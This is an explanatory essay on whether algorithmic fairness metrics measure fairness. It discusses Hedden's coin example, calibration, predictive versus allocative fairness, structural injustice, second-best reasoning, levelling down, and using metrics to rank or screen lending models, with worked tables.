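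Each person receives a weighted coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It does not use the room, and no other method can be expected to predict as well.

Suppose room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. For simplicity, assume the coins in each group land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate. Room A then has 9 heads in the first group and 1 in the second, while room B has 6 and 4. Both rooms have 10 heads among 20 people, so their base rates are equal.

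| Statistic | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted heads | 12/20 = 0.60 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 9/10 = 0.90 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 0.30 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 0.75 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Overall error rate | 4/20 = 0.20 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| Average score of those who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of those who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

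The algorithm fails statistical parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and every other notion Hedden considers except calibration. It fails them because the coins in room B have chances of heads closer to 0.5, which makes their flips harder to predict. The impossibility theorems don't explain this, because they allow these notions to hold together when base rates are equal, as they are here. Despite these failures, nobody in room B has been treated unfairly because of their room.

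If 20 of these 40 people went to each room at random, this exact arrangement would occur about once in 138 billion attempts. That doesn't weaken Hedden's argument, because one possible case that is fair without meeting a condition is enough to show that the condition isn't necessary for fairness.

Calibration still holds in the coin example because people with coins labelled 0.6 can expect heads 60% of the time in either room. Hedden finds it plausible that fairness requires calibration, since otherwise the same score would be evidence of different things in different groups. But calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, because it may also matter whether an algorithm uses people's group membership. Calibration can conflict with a requirement to ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, and people know only that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and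 every coin in room B a 0.3 chance. A calibrated algorithm then has to use the room each person is in. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration and give up the other requirement.

Others would give up calibration too. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people don't regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. A score can also be calibrated for two groups but inaccurate for subgroups within them. If 60% of women with a score of 0.6 repay their loans, the score is calibrated for women, even if 80% of the older women and 40% of the younger ones repay.

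Hedden's conclusion allows that failing one of the other notions can still be evidence of unfairness, for instance because it suggests that the algorithm relies on group membership or a proxy for it. A gap of 0.30 in true positive rates is then a reason to investigate. The strength of that reason depends on what else the auditor knows, including how many people in each group are hard to predict.

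### The reply that people are not coins

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that Hedden's case differs from most machine learning in a morally important way. One can find out a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing that coin a thousand times, but a court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so a tool such as COMPAS relies on data about other, similar people.

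They argue that predicting someone's behaviour from other people's behaviour is wrong unless something justifies it, because it treats the person as an example of a type instead of as an individual. A large enough benefit, such as preventing serious crime, might justify it, but perhaps only if the harm from wrong predictions is proportionate across groups. Equalized odds might be what makes that harm proportionate. If so, fair predictions based on other people's data would require equalized odds, even though fair predictions about coins don't.

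This reply is limited, as its defenders recognise. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Hertweck (2023) doesn't dispute that Hedden's argument is correct, only that it is relevant to people who build machine learning systems. Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which notion ensures proportionate harm, and they show only that equalized odds could be necessary for fairness in such systems.

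Hedden also gives a second version of the argument, which their summary leaves out. It applies to any calibrated algorithm that predicts something about people, such as whether they will default on a loan. If those people are randomly assigned to two rooms, the algorithm's error rates can differ between the rooms without the algorithm being unfair to anyone because of their room. This holds even if the algorithm learned from thousands of other borrowers, so the source of the data doesn't seem to determine whether equal error rates matter.

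A better reply might be that rooms are not like races or sexes. Hedden agrees that room membership has no history of oppression and doesn't influence people's lives. Perhaps unequal error rates are unfair only between groups that do have such a history and influence. But then equalized odds would be necessary for fairness because of facts about society that its formula doesn't include.

### What can be fair or unfair?

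Hedden's argument is about predictions. Hedden says that when a fair prediction contributes to an unjust result, the unfairness may lie in the decision or in society, and so may the best remedy. For example, a rush-hour charge for driving in the city takes a larger share of a poor driver's income, but a government could cut taxes for low earners instead of scrapping the charge. What a fairness metric measures therefore depends on which things can be fair or unfair.

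The Fairness Metrics Ontology treats a notion as a property of a model, so a metric describes the model much as an accuracy score does. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) offers some moral grounds for this view. It defends a standard of "predictive justice" for models, separate from the justice of the decisions people make with them. Under this theory, worse performance for systematically disadvantaged groups can be grounds for criticising a model, whatever its later effects. A gap in error rates could then measure something wrong with a model before anyone uses it.

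In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) argue that satisfying a fairness notion is not the same as being fair. Following Aristotle, they hold that fairness concerns how people treat people, and requires treating equals equally and unequals unequally. A model doesn't act towards anyone, so it can't be unfair in itself, although its errors can lead to unfair treatment.

Suppose two applicants have the same income and credit history on file, but one has a 90% chance of repaying and the other 70%. The model gives both a score of 0.8. If the bank lends to everyone with at least a 60% chance of repaying, both applicants get the loans they should. If it requires 75%, the second applicant gets a loan despite falling short of the requirement. The model's errors are the same in both cases, but they change how the bank treats an applicant only when it requires 75%. On this view, a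 metric calculated from scores measures a risk of unfair treatment. To measure the treatment itself, an auditor also needs to know the bank's lending rule.

Bothmann and colleagues would ideally compare each person's score with their true probability. Since nobody can observe that probability, they recommend checking calibration in every subgroup that an auditor can identify. For protected attributes such as ethnicity, they add that the real world may be the wrong standard. If police re-arrest members of one ethnic group more often, society may decide that defendants shouldn't bear the consequences. The right benchmark is then each defendant's probability of reoffending in an imagined world where ethnicity has no effect on it. A model could be perfectly calibrated on real records while its scores are far from that benchmark, and metrics based on those records would not detect the problem.

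Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, divides the system into a predictive model, which estimates something such as an applicant's chance of defaulting, and a decision function, which turns the estimate into an action. In Beigang's example, the model estimates that Alice, an applicant who earns $35,000 and has never paid late, has a 14.8% chance of defaulting. The decision function grants loans to applicants whose estimated chance is below 30%, so Alice gets one. With a limit of 10%, the same prediction would have led to a refusal.

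A prediction can be biased even when the outcome is just, and vice versa. Beigang imagines an employer who wrongly believes that women can't work hard, but hires a woman anyway because her qualifications far exceed the other candidate's. Another employer correctly predicts that applicants whose parents work at the company will be more productive, and so prefers them. Few non-Christian applicants have such parents, because many are the children of recent immigrants, so the policy denies equally talented people an equal chance of a job.

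Beigang defines allocative fairness, the fairness of the decision function, on the assumption that predictions are perfect. This suggests a way to tell whether a gap comes from the bank's lending policy or from its predictions. With perfect predictions, the gap in selection rates would still be 0.10, so it comes from the policy of lending to those who will repay. The gap in false positive rates would disappear, so it comes from prediction errors. An auditor who objects to the gap in selection rates should therefore question the policy, because a more accurate model would not remove that gap.

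Some philosophers look beyond the system to the social structures around it. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) observes that fairness metrics usually draw on ideals of distributive justice, and argues that the field doesn't account for injustices that arise from social structures. *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022) applies a similar idea to healthcare, describing AI bias as existing when AI systems interact with other social factors to worsen existing inequalities.

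A metric for one model can miss such interactions. Suppose a town has five banks, and each refuses 10% of group A and 12% of group B. If the banks decide independently, only about one person in 40,000 in group B will be refused by all five. If all five use the same model, they will refuse the same people, and 12% of group B will be unable to borrow from any of them. The gap between the groups at each bank is 2 percentage points in both cases. If the injustice lies in how institutions combine, this gap measures at most one bank's contribution to it.

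Hertweck and colleagues use "structural injustice" in a narrower sense that group metrics can capture. They start with a theory of what people are owed, then ask whether departures from it fall more heavily on some groups. If everyone who would repay is owed a loan, the lending model's refusals wrong 12 of the 60 people in group A who would repay and 10 of the 50 in group B. That is 20% of those owed a loan in each group, so there is no structural injustice in this sense, although the bank has wronged 22 people. The difference in true positive rates measures how unevenly the wrongs are distributed, not how many there are, so it is 0 here and would still be 0 if the bank refused 80% of those owed a loan in each group.

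## Is a model that is closer to a fairness notion fairer?

An auditor who has to choose between two imperfect models will usually recommend the one with the better value on a fairness metric. If one lending model's true positive rates differ by 10 percentage points between groups and another's by 2, the model with the 2-point gap seems fairer. The reasoning behind this has three premises:

- Ideal: a model that satisfies the notion is as fair as it can be in the respect that the notion covers.
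- Measurement: the metric shows how far each model is from satisfying the notion.
- Nearness: the closer a model is to satisfying the notion, the fairer it is.
- Conclusion: of two models that fail the notion, the one with the better value on the metric is fairer.

Hedden's coin example casts doubt on the ideal premise because it shows that a fair prediction can fail almost every standard notion. An auditor can avoid this problem by using a notion only where there is a good argument for it. The measurement premise is incomplete because two metrics for the same notion can rank the same models differently. The auditor therefore also needs a reason for choosing one metric.

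The nearness premise needs its own defence, because it doesn't follow from the other two. Suppose a doctor prescribes two drugs, one of which prevents a dangerous side effect of the other. A patient who takes only the drug with the side effect is following more of the prescription than a patient who takes neither, but may end up sicker. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "fallacy of approximation" for the assumption that coming closer to an ideal must be better.

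The theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956, addresses a related problem in economics. An ideal market has to meet several conditions, and if one cannot be met, meeting more of the others can make things worse. For example, a monopoly that owns a polluting factory will usually produce less than competing firms would, and so pollute less. Breaking up the monopoly would meet one more condition of an ideal market, but if nobody controls the pollution, people may be worse off.

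A bank can face the same problem. Suppose patchy credit records make scores in group B 10 points too low, and the bank adds 10 points to make up for it. Ideally the records would be accurate and the bank would treat everyone's recorded score in the same way, but at present neither condition holds. If the bank stops adding points, it will meet the second condition. But if its cut-off is 60, it will then refuse an applicant from group B whose score should be 65 but is recorded as 55.

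The theory shows that moving closer to an ideal isn't guaranteed to help, but it doesn't show that doing so usually does harm. The situation it describes is normal for fairness notions, because every model fails at least one of the standard notions when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. An auditor therefore can't assume that moving closer to another notion is an improvement overall.

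### What the size of a gap leaves out

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) argues that most research on fair machine learning relies on this kind of reasoning. Researchers start with an idea of a fair world, use it as their target, and interpret the size of a disparity as the distance from that ideal. Political philosophers call the large-scale version of this approach ideal theory. Non-ideal theorists instead start from actual injustices and ask what causes them and who should correct them.

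One of their objections is that the ideal may omit something important. They imagine a judge who denies parole to every defendant. Every gap in parole rates between groups is 0, but many defendants have been denied parole they deserved.

Gaps of the same size can also have different causes. In American higher education, Asian students are overrepresented relative to white students despite a history of discrimination against them, while Black students are underrepresented because of such discrimination. Both disparities violate statistical parity. If each were 5 percentage points, they would count as equally serious under the metric, and a university that relied on it would try to remove both in the same way.

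These two examples count against the ideal premise more than against nearness, since they show that equal rates are not all that matters and that unequal rates are not always unjust. Their example of a misguided remedy bears more directly on nearness. Some methods forbid a model to use gender but still require it to select men and women at equal rates. When researchers applied such a method to real data on graduate admissions in computer science, the model used an applicant's subfield as a stand-in for gender. It favoured applicants in subfields popular with women, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. These invented numbers show the effect:

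| Applicants | Number | Admitted before | Admitted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in machine learning | 40 | 12 | 8 |
| Women in human-computer interaction | 60 | 3 | 12 |
| Men in machine learning | 80 | 24 | 16 |
| Men in human-computer interaction | 20 | 1 | 4 |

The department admits 40 people in both cases. The gap between men's and women's admission rates falls from 10 percentage points (25% against 15%) to 0, and women gain five places overall. But fewer women enter machine learning, where they are scarcest. Comparing men's and women's rates within each subfield wouldn't reveal this, because those rates are equal before and after. Fazelpour and Lipton add that such a policy may encourage women to apply only to the subfields where they are already well represented.

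They accept that metrics are useful for finding disparities that need investigation, but object to treating a good value as proof of fairness. Their example is the hiring company Pymetrics, which used statistical parity alone to claim that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias".

They also interpret the impossibility theorems as showing that one decision-maker can't reach the ideal in every respect at once, not that fairness is impossible, as some people conclude. A bank, for example, controls its own predictions but not the history that made the groups' base rates differ. The ideal doesn't determine which gap the bank should close.

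### Sen on comparing imperfect options

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen makes a more general objection to ranking options against an ideal. In his lecture *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2008) compares the United States at a time when over 40 million people had no medical insurance with an otherwise identical country where everyone is insured. Neither is perfectly just, so a theory that only describes perfect justice classes both as "not just", although the difference between them clearly matters.

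A fairness notion has the same limitation, since models with gaps of 2 and 10 points both fail it. A metric distinguishes them by adding a distance. However, Sahlgren's *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* describes Sen's further argument that two options can be equally far from an ideal in different respects. For example, one model might have a 10-point gap in true positive rates and no gap in false positive rates, and another the reverse. They are equally far from equalized odds by the average gap, but a lender and a court could have good reasons to choose different models.

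Sen also argues that we don't need an ideal to compare alternatives, just as we can judge whether a Picasso is better than a Dalí without identifying the perfect painting. Sahlgren applies this to models, arguing that an auditor can rank them by some measure of unfairness without a target such as zero disparity. Sahlgren cites a proposal by Michelle Lee and Luciano Floridi to compare a model with the process it would replace. If a lending model approves more creditworthy applicants from both groups than the bank's loan officers did, it is an improvement for both groups, whether or not it satisfies any fairness notion.

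Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) quotes the claim in Sen's book that "the identification of fully just social arrangements is neither necessary nor sufficient" for choosing policies. The post accepts that the ideal is not sufficient, which is the easier part to defend. Whether it is necessary depends on what counts as an ideal. Someone comparing two paintings needs some idea of what makes a painting good but doesn't need a perfect painting.

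### The case for keeping ideals

The best defence of ideals rests on this need for a standard. A gap of 2 points is better than one of 10 only if it is wrong to give equally creditworthy people unequal chances. Equality of opportunity explains why it is wrong, and without that principle the auditor has no reason to prefer the smaller gap. Sahlgren concedes that even a purely comparative approach requires some standard, though not a complete account of perfect fairness. Gledhill argues in *In Defense of Transcendental Institutionalism* that Sen's case works against ideals meant to hold whatever the facts, such as those of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, but not against John Rawls's approach.

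An ideal can also be a long-term target. Sahlgren warns that a series of second-best choices is not guaranteed to improve justice in the long run. Suppose a bank predicts badly for group B because it has few repayment records for that group. For a year, it could lend to some group B applicants it would normally refuse, to learn which of them repay. Many would default, so the gap in false positive rates might widen that year, but better data could later let the bank make both groups' error rates low and nearly equal. An auditor who always preferred the smaller gap would reject the plan.

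In this example, the ideal is a good guide even though the bank temporarily moves away from it. The defence therefore supports using a fairness notion as a goal, but not the premise that each step towards it makes a model fairer. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whose account of non-ideal theory Fazelpour and Lipton adopt, gives ideals a more modest role, treating them as hypotheses about how to solve a problem, which people should revise if they don't work in practice.

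### Levelling down

The clearest problem for the premise that a model closer to a fairness notion is fairer is that a model can satisfy the notion by making every group worse off. Suppose each of two groups contains 100 people who would repay a loan, and a bank's model approves 80 of them in one group and 70 in the other. The bank then equalizes the true positive rates by switching to a model that approves 60 in each group.

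| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy people approved in group A | 80 | 60 |
| Creditworthy people approved in group B | 70 | 60 |
| Difference in true positive rates | 10 points | 0 |
| Ratio of true positive rates | 0.875 | 1 |

The new model satisfies equality of opportunity but leaves 30 additional creditworthy people without a loan. Philosophers call this levelling down. No metric of equality of opportunity can rank the old model above the new one, because every such metric takes its perfect value when a model satisfies the notion.

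One response is that the new model is fairer but worse. Hertweck and colleagues note that the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin defend equality as the best description of justice, before any compromise with other values, even when equality involves levelling down. On this view, the nearness premise still holds, but a fairer model is not necessarily better overall, and the bank may have good reason to keep the less fair one.

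The other response is that the new model isn't fairer in any way, since it helps nobody and the people it was meant to help would object to it. Hertweck and colleagues describe ten people who each need five units of food to survive, when only 40 units are available. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, whereas an unequal distribution could save eight. Someone who thinks the equal distribution is in no way better must reject the idea that equality is valuable in itself.

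One alternative is to require a minimum rate for every group, which Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues call "levelling up". With a minimum of 70%, the old model passes and the new one fails. This is a different notion from equality of opportunity because it allows any gap between the groups' rates as long as both meet the minimum.

### A measure that combines relative and absolute performance

Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, observed levelling down in experiments on intersectional groups. A common measure for such groups, differential fairness, is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's performance on the best-performing group and on the worst. It is 0 whenever the model performs equally on all groups, regardless of how well it performs.

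One experiment used about 200,000 photographs to train models to recognise smiling faces. Compared with an ordinary model, a fairness method called FairGrad raised the lowest false positive rate of any group from 8% to 14% and the highest from 36% to 39%. Differential fairness nevertheless improved slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34. That change is smaller than the variation between training runs, but the measure did not reflect the higher error rates for both the best-off and the worst-off groups.

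Their alternative is a weighted average of an absolute part and a relative part:

unfairness = α × (1 − worst) + (1 − α) × [1 − (1 − best)/(1 − worst)]

Here "best" and "worst" are the performance of the best and worst groups, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The absolute part is the worst group's error rate. The relative part is the proportion by which the best group's error rate is lower than the worst group's.

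The paper's printed formula leaves out the "1 −" at the start of the square brackets, apparently by mistake. Without it, groups that perform equally would get the worst possible value on the relative part. The paper's worked comparison of two models matches the corrected formula, but its results tables match the printed one, so the scores in those tables are unreliable evidence about fairness. The error rates for FairGrad and the differential fairness values don't depend on this formula.

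For the two lending models, the corrected formula gives these values:

| Weight on the absolute part (α) | Rates of 80% and 70% | Rates of 60% and 60% | Fairer by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 60% and 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 60% and 60% |
| 0.75 | 0.308 | 0.300 | 60% and 60% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 80% and 70% |

Maheshwari and colleagues recommend setting α to 0.5 by default and to 0.75 when the worst-off group matters most. At both values, the measure still ranks the levelled-down model as fairer, and the order changes only when α is above about 0.77. The measure penalises levelling down, but whether the penalty is large enough to change the ranking depends on the user's choice of α.

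This measure is a metric of equality of opportunity only when α is 0. Otherwise, the score approaches 0 only as every group's true positive rate approaches 100%, a much stricter condition than equality. For example, a model with true positive rates of 60% in both groups satisfies equality of opportunity but scores 0.20 at the default weight. The measure combines equal treatment with good treatment, and α sets the trade-off between them. That may be a better basis for choosing a model, but reporting the result as the distance from equality of opportunity would be wrong.

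### How the deviations fall across groups

No real system gives everyone exactly what they should receive, so Hertweck and colleagues ask both how far individuals' treatment departs from the ideal and whether those departures fall more heavily on some groups. Fairness metrics cover only the second question.

They show that the two questions can have different answers. In their grading example, all the students deserve a B, but a biased teacher gives a C to everyone in a small group. In their coin-toss example, a bank clerk decides each loan by tossing a coin. Suppose there are 95 students in the large group and 5 in the small one, a B is worth one point more than a C, and a loan is worth one point more than a refusal. Among the students, and among applicants who would repay, the results are:

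| | Variance among individuals | Difference between group averages |
|---|---|---|
| Biased teacher | 0.05 | 1 |
| Coin toss | 0.25 | About 0 |

Measured by the variance, the teacher's grades are much closer to the ideal of equal results for equally deserving people, but all their departures from that ideal affect one group. The coin toss produces far more inequality between individuals without favouring either group.

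Their wage example makes the same point for maximin, which gives priority to the worst-off. Group B is a marginalised group, and the two groups have similar talents and motivation. These are the hourly wages, in euros, under two arrangements:

| | Group A | Group B | Group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 10, 30, 50 | 20, 40, 60 | 30 and 40 |
| Separated | 40, 50, 60 | 10, 20, 30 | 50 and 20 |

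Both arrangements contain the same six wages, and the lowest is €10 in each. Any metric that ignores who earns which wage must therefore rate them equally. Hertweck and colleagues argue that someone who accepts maximin and cares about groups should prefer the mixed arrangement, because the separated one leaves all the lowest wages in group B. (Six people are too few to show a pattern, so they ask readers to assume that the differences are statistically significant.)

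An auditor therefore needs at least two metrics, one for how far individuals are from what they should receive and one for how unevenly groups are affected. The choice of group metric also depends on the theory of justice. Suppose everyone needs 100 units of food to survive. In one group, 95% of people have 104 units and 5% have none, so the average is about 99. In another, 95% have 99 units and 5% have 200, so the average is about 104. The second group has the higher average, but 95% of its members have too little to survive. If having enough is what matters, the auditor should compare the share of people in each group who have at least 100 units, not the averages.

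This account also explains what is wrong with levelling down. If everyone who would repay should get a loan, the model with rates of 80% and 70% wrongly refuses 50 of the 200 creditworthy people. The model with rates of 60% makes the number of wrongful refusals equal across the two groups, but raises the total to 80.

When the two metrics conflict, Hertweck and colleagues regard how to balance them as a moral question. They mention making the group condition a strict constraint and then choosing the model that best fulfils the theory of justice. But if the only candidates are these two models and the constraint is equal true positive rates, this procedure selects the levelled-down model. Requiring a minimum rate for each group, which they also discuss, would avoid that result.

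### Ranking models and setting conditions

Sahlgren (2023), in *Using Fairness Metrics as Decision-Making Procedures*, observes that people expect fairness metrics both to compare the available models and to define an absolute condition that a model must satisfy to count as fair. Sahlgren argues that a metric can guide a decision only if it does both, by classifying models as permissible, impermissible or required, and by ordering them accordingly. This requires a clear threshold, because otherwise developers must judge for themselves whether a gap is acceptable. A framework with several metrics also needs a rule for resolving conflicts, such as always giving one metric priority.

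Formally, a single metric can both rank models and, with a limit added, define a thresholded notion that each model passes or fails. The ranking and the pass/fail results are always consistent, because every model that passes has a smaller gap than every model that fails.

However, the two uses need different justifications. To set a condition, the bank has to defend one cut-off, and it doesn't matter whether a gap of 2 points is better than one of 4. To rank models, it has to defend the nearness premise for every pair it compares. A bank could reasonably treat a gap above 5 points as a reason to reject a model, while denying that the remaining model with the smallest gap is the fairest. It could also rank models by their gaps but accept none of them because all the gaps are too large.

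A third lending model has true positive rates of 74% and 72%, again with 100 creditworthy people in each group. This example shows how much the comparison depends on the measure chosen for each purpose.

| | 80% and 70% | 74% and 72% | 60% and 60% | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the rates | 10 points | 2 points | 0 | 60% and 60% |
| Lower of the two rates | 70% | 72% | 60% | 74% and 72% |
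| Creditworthy people refused | 50 | 54 | 80 | 80% and 70% |

If the bank uses the gap both to reject models and to rank them, with a limit of 5 points, it rejects the model with rates of 80% and 70% and ranks the levelled-down model first. It could instead require a true positive rate of at least 70% in every group, then choose the model with the smallest gap among those that pass. It would then reject the levelled-down model and select the one with rates of 74% and 72%. Compared with the model at 80% and 70%, the selected model approves loans for two more creditworthy people in group B and six fewer in group A, so the bank still has to justify the exchange.
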